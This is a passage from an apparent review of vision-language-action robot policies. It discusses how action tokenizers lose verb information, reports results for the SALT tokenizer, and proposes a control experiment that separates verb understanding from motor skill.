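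*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, August 2026) offers another explanation for why VLAs handle verbs poorly. It argues that the usual way of turning movements into tokens discards distinctions that verbs express. The tokenizer, the program that does the conversion, learns or follows rules that keep the reconstructed movement numerically close to the original, but numerical closeness is a poor guide to meaning. For example, a push and a grasp can begin with the same approach and differ mainly in when the gripper closes, which only one of the seven numbers at each step records. Two pushes in different directions have very different numbers, although the same verb describes both.

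Linguists distinguish result verbs from manner verbs. "Open" names an outcome, so a photograph of the final state can be enough to recognise it. "Throw" and "toss", an example from Ma and colleagues, differ in manner, so telling them apart requires knowing the path of the object and the arm. LOReL could not represent differences in manner because its classifier compared only two images.

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of information in 27,271 recordings from BRIDGE, whose instructions contained 17 common verbs. If V is the verb and X is what a classifier knows about the recording, then

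I(V; X) = H(V) − H(V | X)

is the uncertainty about the verb that disappears once X is known. They let X be the recorded movement, the first and last images, or both. The images contributed 0.282 bits that the movement did not contain, and the movement contributed 0.059 bits that the images did not. Most of that second, small amount came from "move" and "put". For "fold", the movement added nothing, since the folded object gives the verb away.

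The same measurement on tokens from three kinds of tokenizer showed that all three preserved less information about the verb than the original movements did. Stronger compression generally lost more of it.

As a remedy, they built SALT, a tokenizer with an additional training goal. A frozen language model has to reproduce the instruction from the tokens, so merging movements that people describe differently now raises the training error:

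error = reconstruction error + codebook error + λ · (error in reproducing the instruction).

To test it, they trained the same small VLA with three tokenizers and ran 96 simulated trials with each. Verb recovery in the table measures how well the verb can be guessed from the tokens, with all 17 verbs weighted equally.

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error | Verb recovery | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
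| FAST | 0.113 | 30.3 | 31.2% |
| VQ-VAE | 0.080 | 37.3 | 42.7% |
| SALT | 0.088 | 39.1 | 71.9% |
| Original movements, no tokens | – | 53.0 | – |

SALT and the VQ-VAE tokenizer differ only in the language goal, so that goal very probably produced SALT's 29.2-point gain. SALT performed better despite reproducing movements slightly less accurately. Some of its codes became specific to one verb. One occurs almost only in "flip" recordings, and another covers both "turn" and "lever vertical to front", which describes the same action without the verb.

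It is much less clear that better handling of verbs explains the gain. Verb recovery from the tokens rose by only 1.8 points. In three of the four test tasks the robot has to put something somewhere, and in the fourth it has to stack two blocks, so the policy never had to choose between two verbs for the same objects. Neither verb is new to a policy trained on BRIDGE. The language goal may instead have helped by producing tokens that are easier to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the more orderly codes caused the higher success.

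Blurred tokens can be at most one cause among several, because π0.5 outputs continuous values instead of tokens and still followed the wrong verb in half of the *PerturBot* trials.

### A control for language and motor skill

One way to separate a policy that can't interpret a verb from one that can't perform the action is to teach the movement under another name:

1. Test the policy with "untie the shoelace" and note its success rate, S₀, and what the robot attempts.
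2. Record people untying shoelaces with the robot, and label every recording "undo the shoelace". The word "untie" must not occur anywhere in the robot data.
3. From the same starting positions, record a second action, such as picking up the shoe. Otherwise the sight of a tied shoe would be enough to trigger the new movement.
4. Train the policy on both sets. Then test it with the taught wording (success rate S₁) and with "untie the shoelace" (S₂).

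S₁ − S₂ is how much the unfamiliar word lowers the success rate once the robot has learned the movement, and S₂ − S₀ is how much the demonstrations raise it. Suppose S₀ is 5% and S₁ is 80%. If S₂ is 75%, the policy can interpret "untie" and previously lacked only the movement. If S₂ is 10%, the robot has learned the movement, but the word does not trigger it.

In the second case, the robot might have been able to untie the lace all along. To find out, researchers would have to request the task without words before the new training, by showing the robot a video of a person doing it. If the robot unties the lace after watching the video but not after reading the instruction, language was the obstacle. If it fails both times, the question stays open, because the policy may also be poor at following videos.

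In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that accepts both kinds of request. They used 43 simulated RoboTwin tasks and a much larger collection of robot recordings, then tested the policy on seven withheld tasks. Guided by videos of human hands, it succeeded in 47.0% of trials, 29.5 points more than LingBot-VA, the best earlier model of this type. This is the strongest later result on unseen tasks, but it compares two different models, whereas the control requires the same model's scores with the video and with the words alone. Even the video condition may involve language, since they paired every training video with a written instruction.

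No published study appears to have run the whole control. LOReL covers the case where the robot can already perform the movement, but mostly in tasks that do not depend on the verb. The additional videos for DreamZero changed what the policy had learned about the movement but not the wording of the request. DreamGen comes closest to the teaching step, because its policy learned to pour from 50 generated examples. Testing that policy with a synonym absent from those examples, such as "tip the water out", would supply the missing measurement without new demonstrations.
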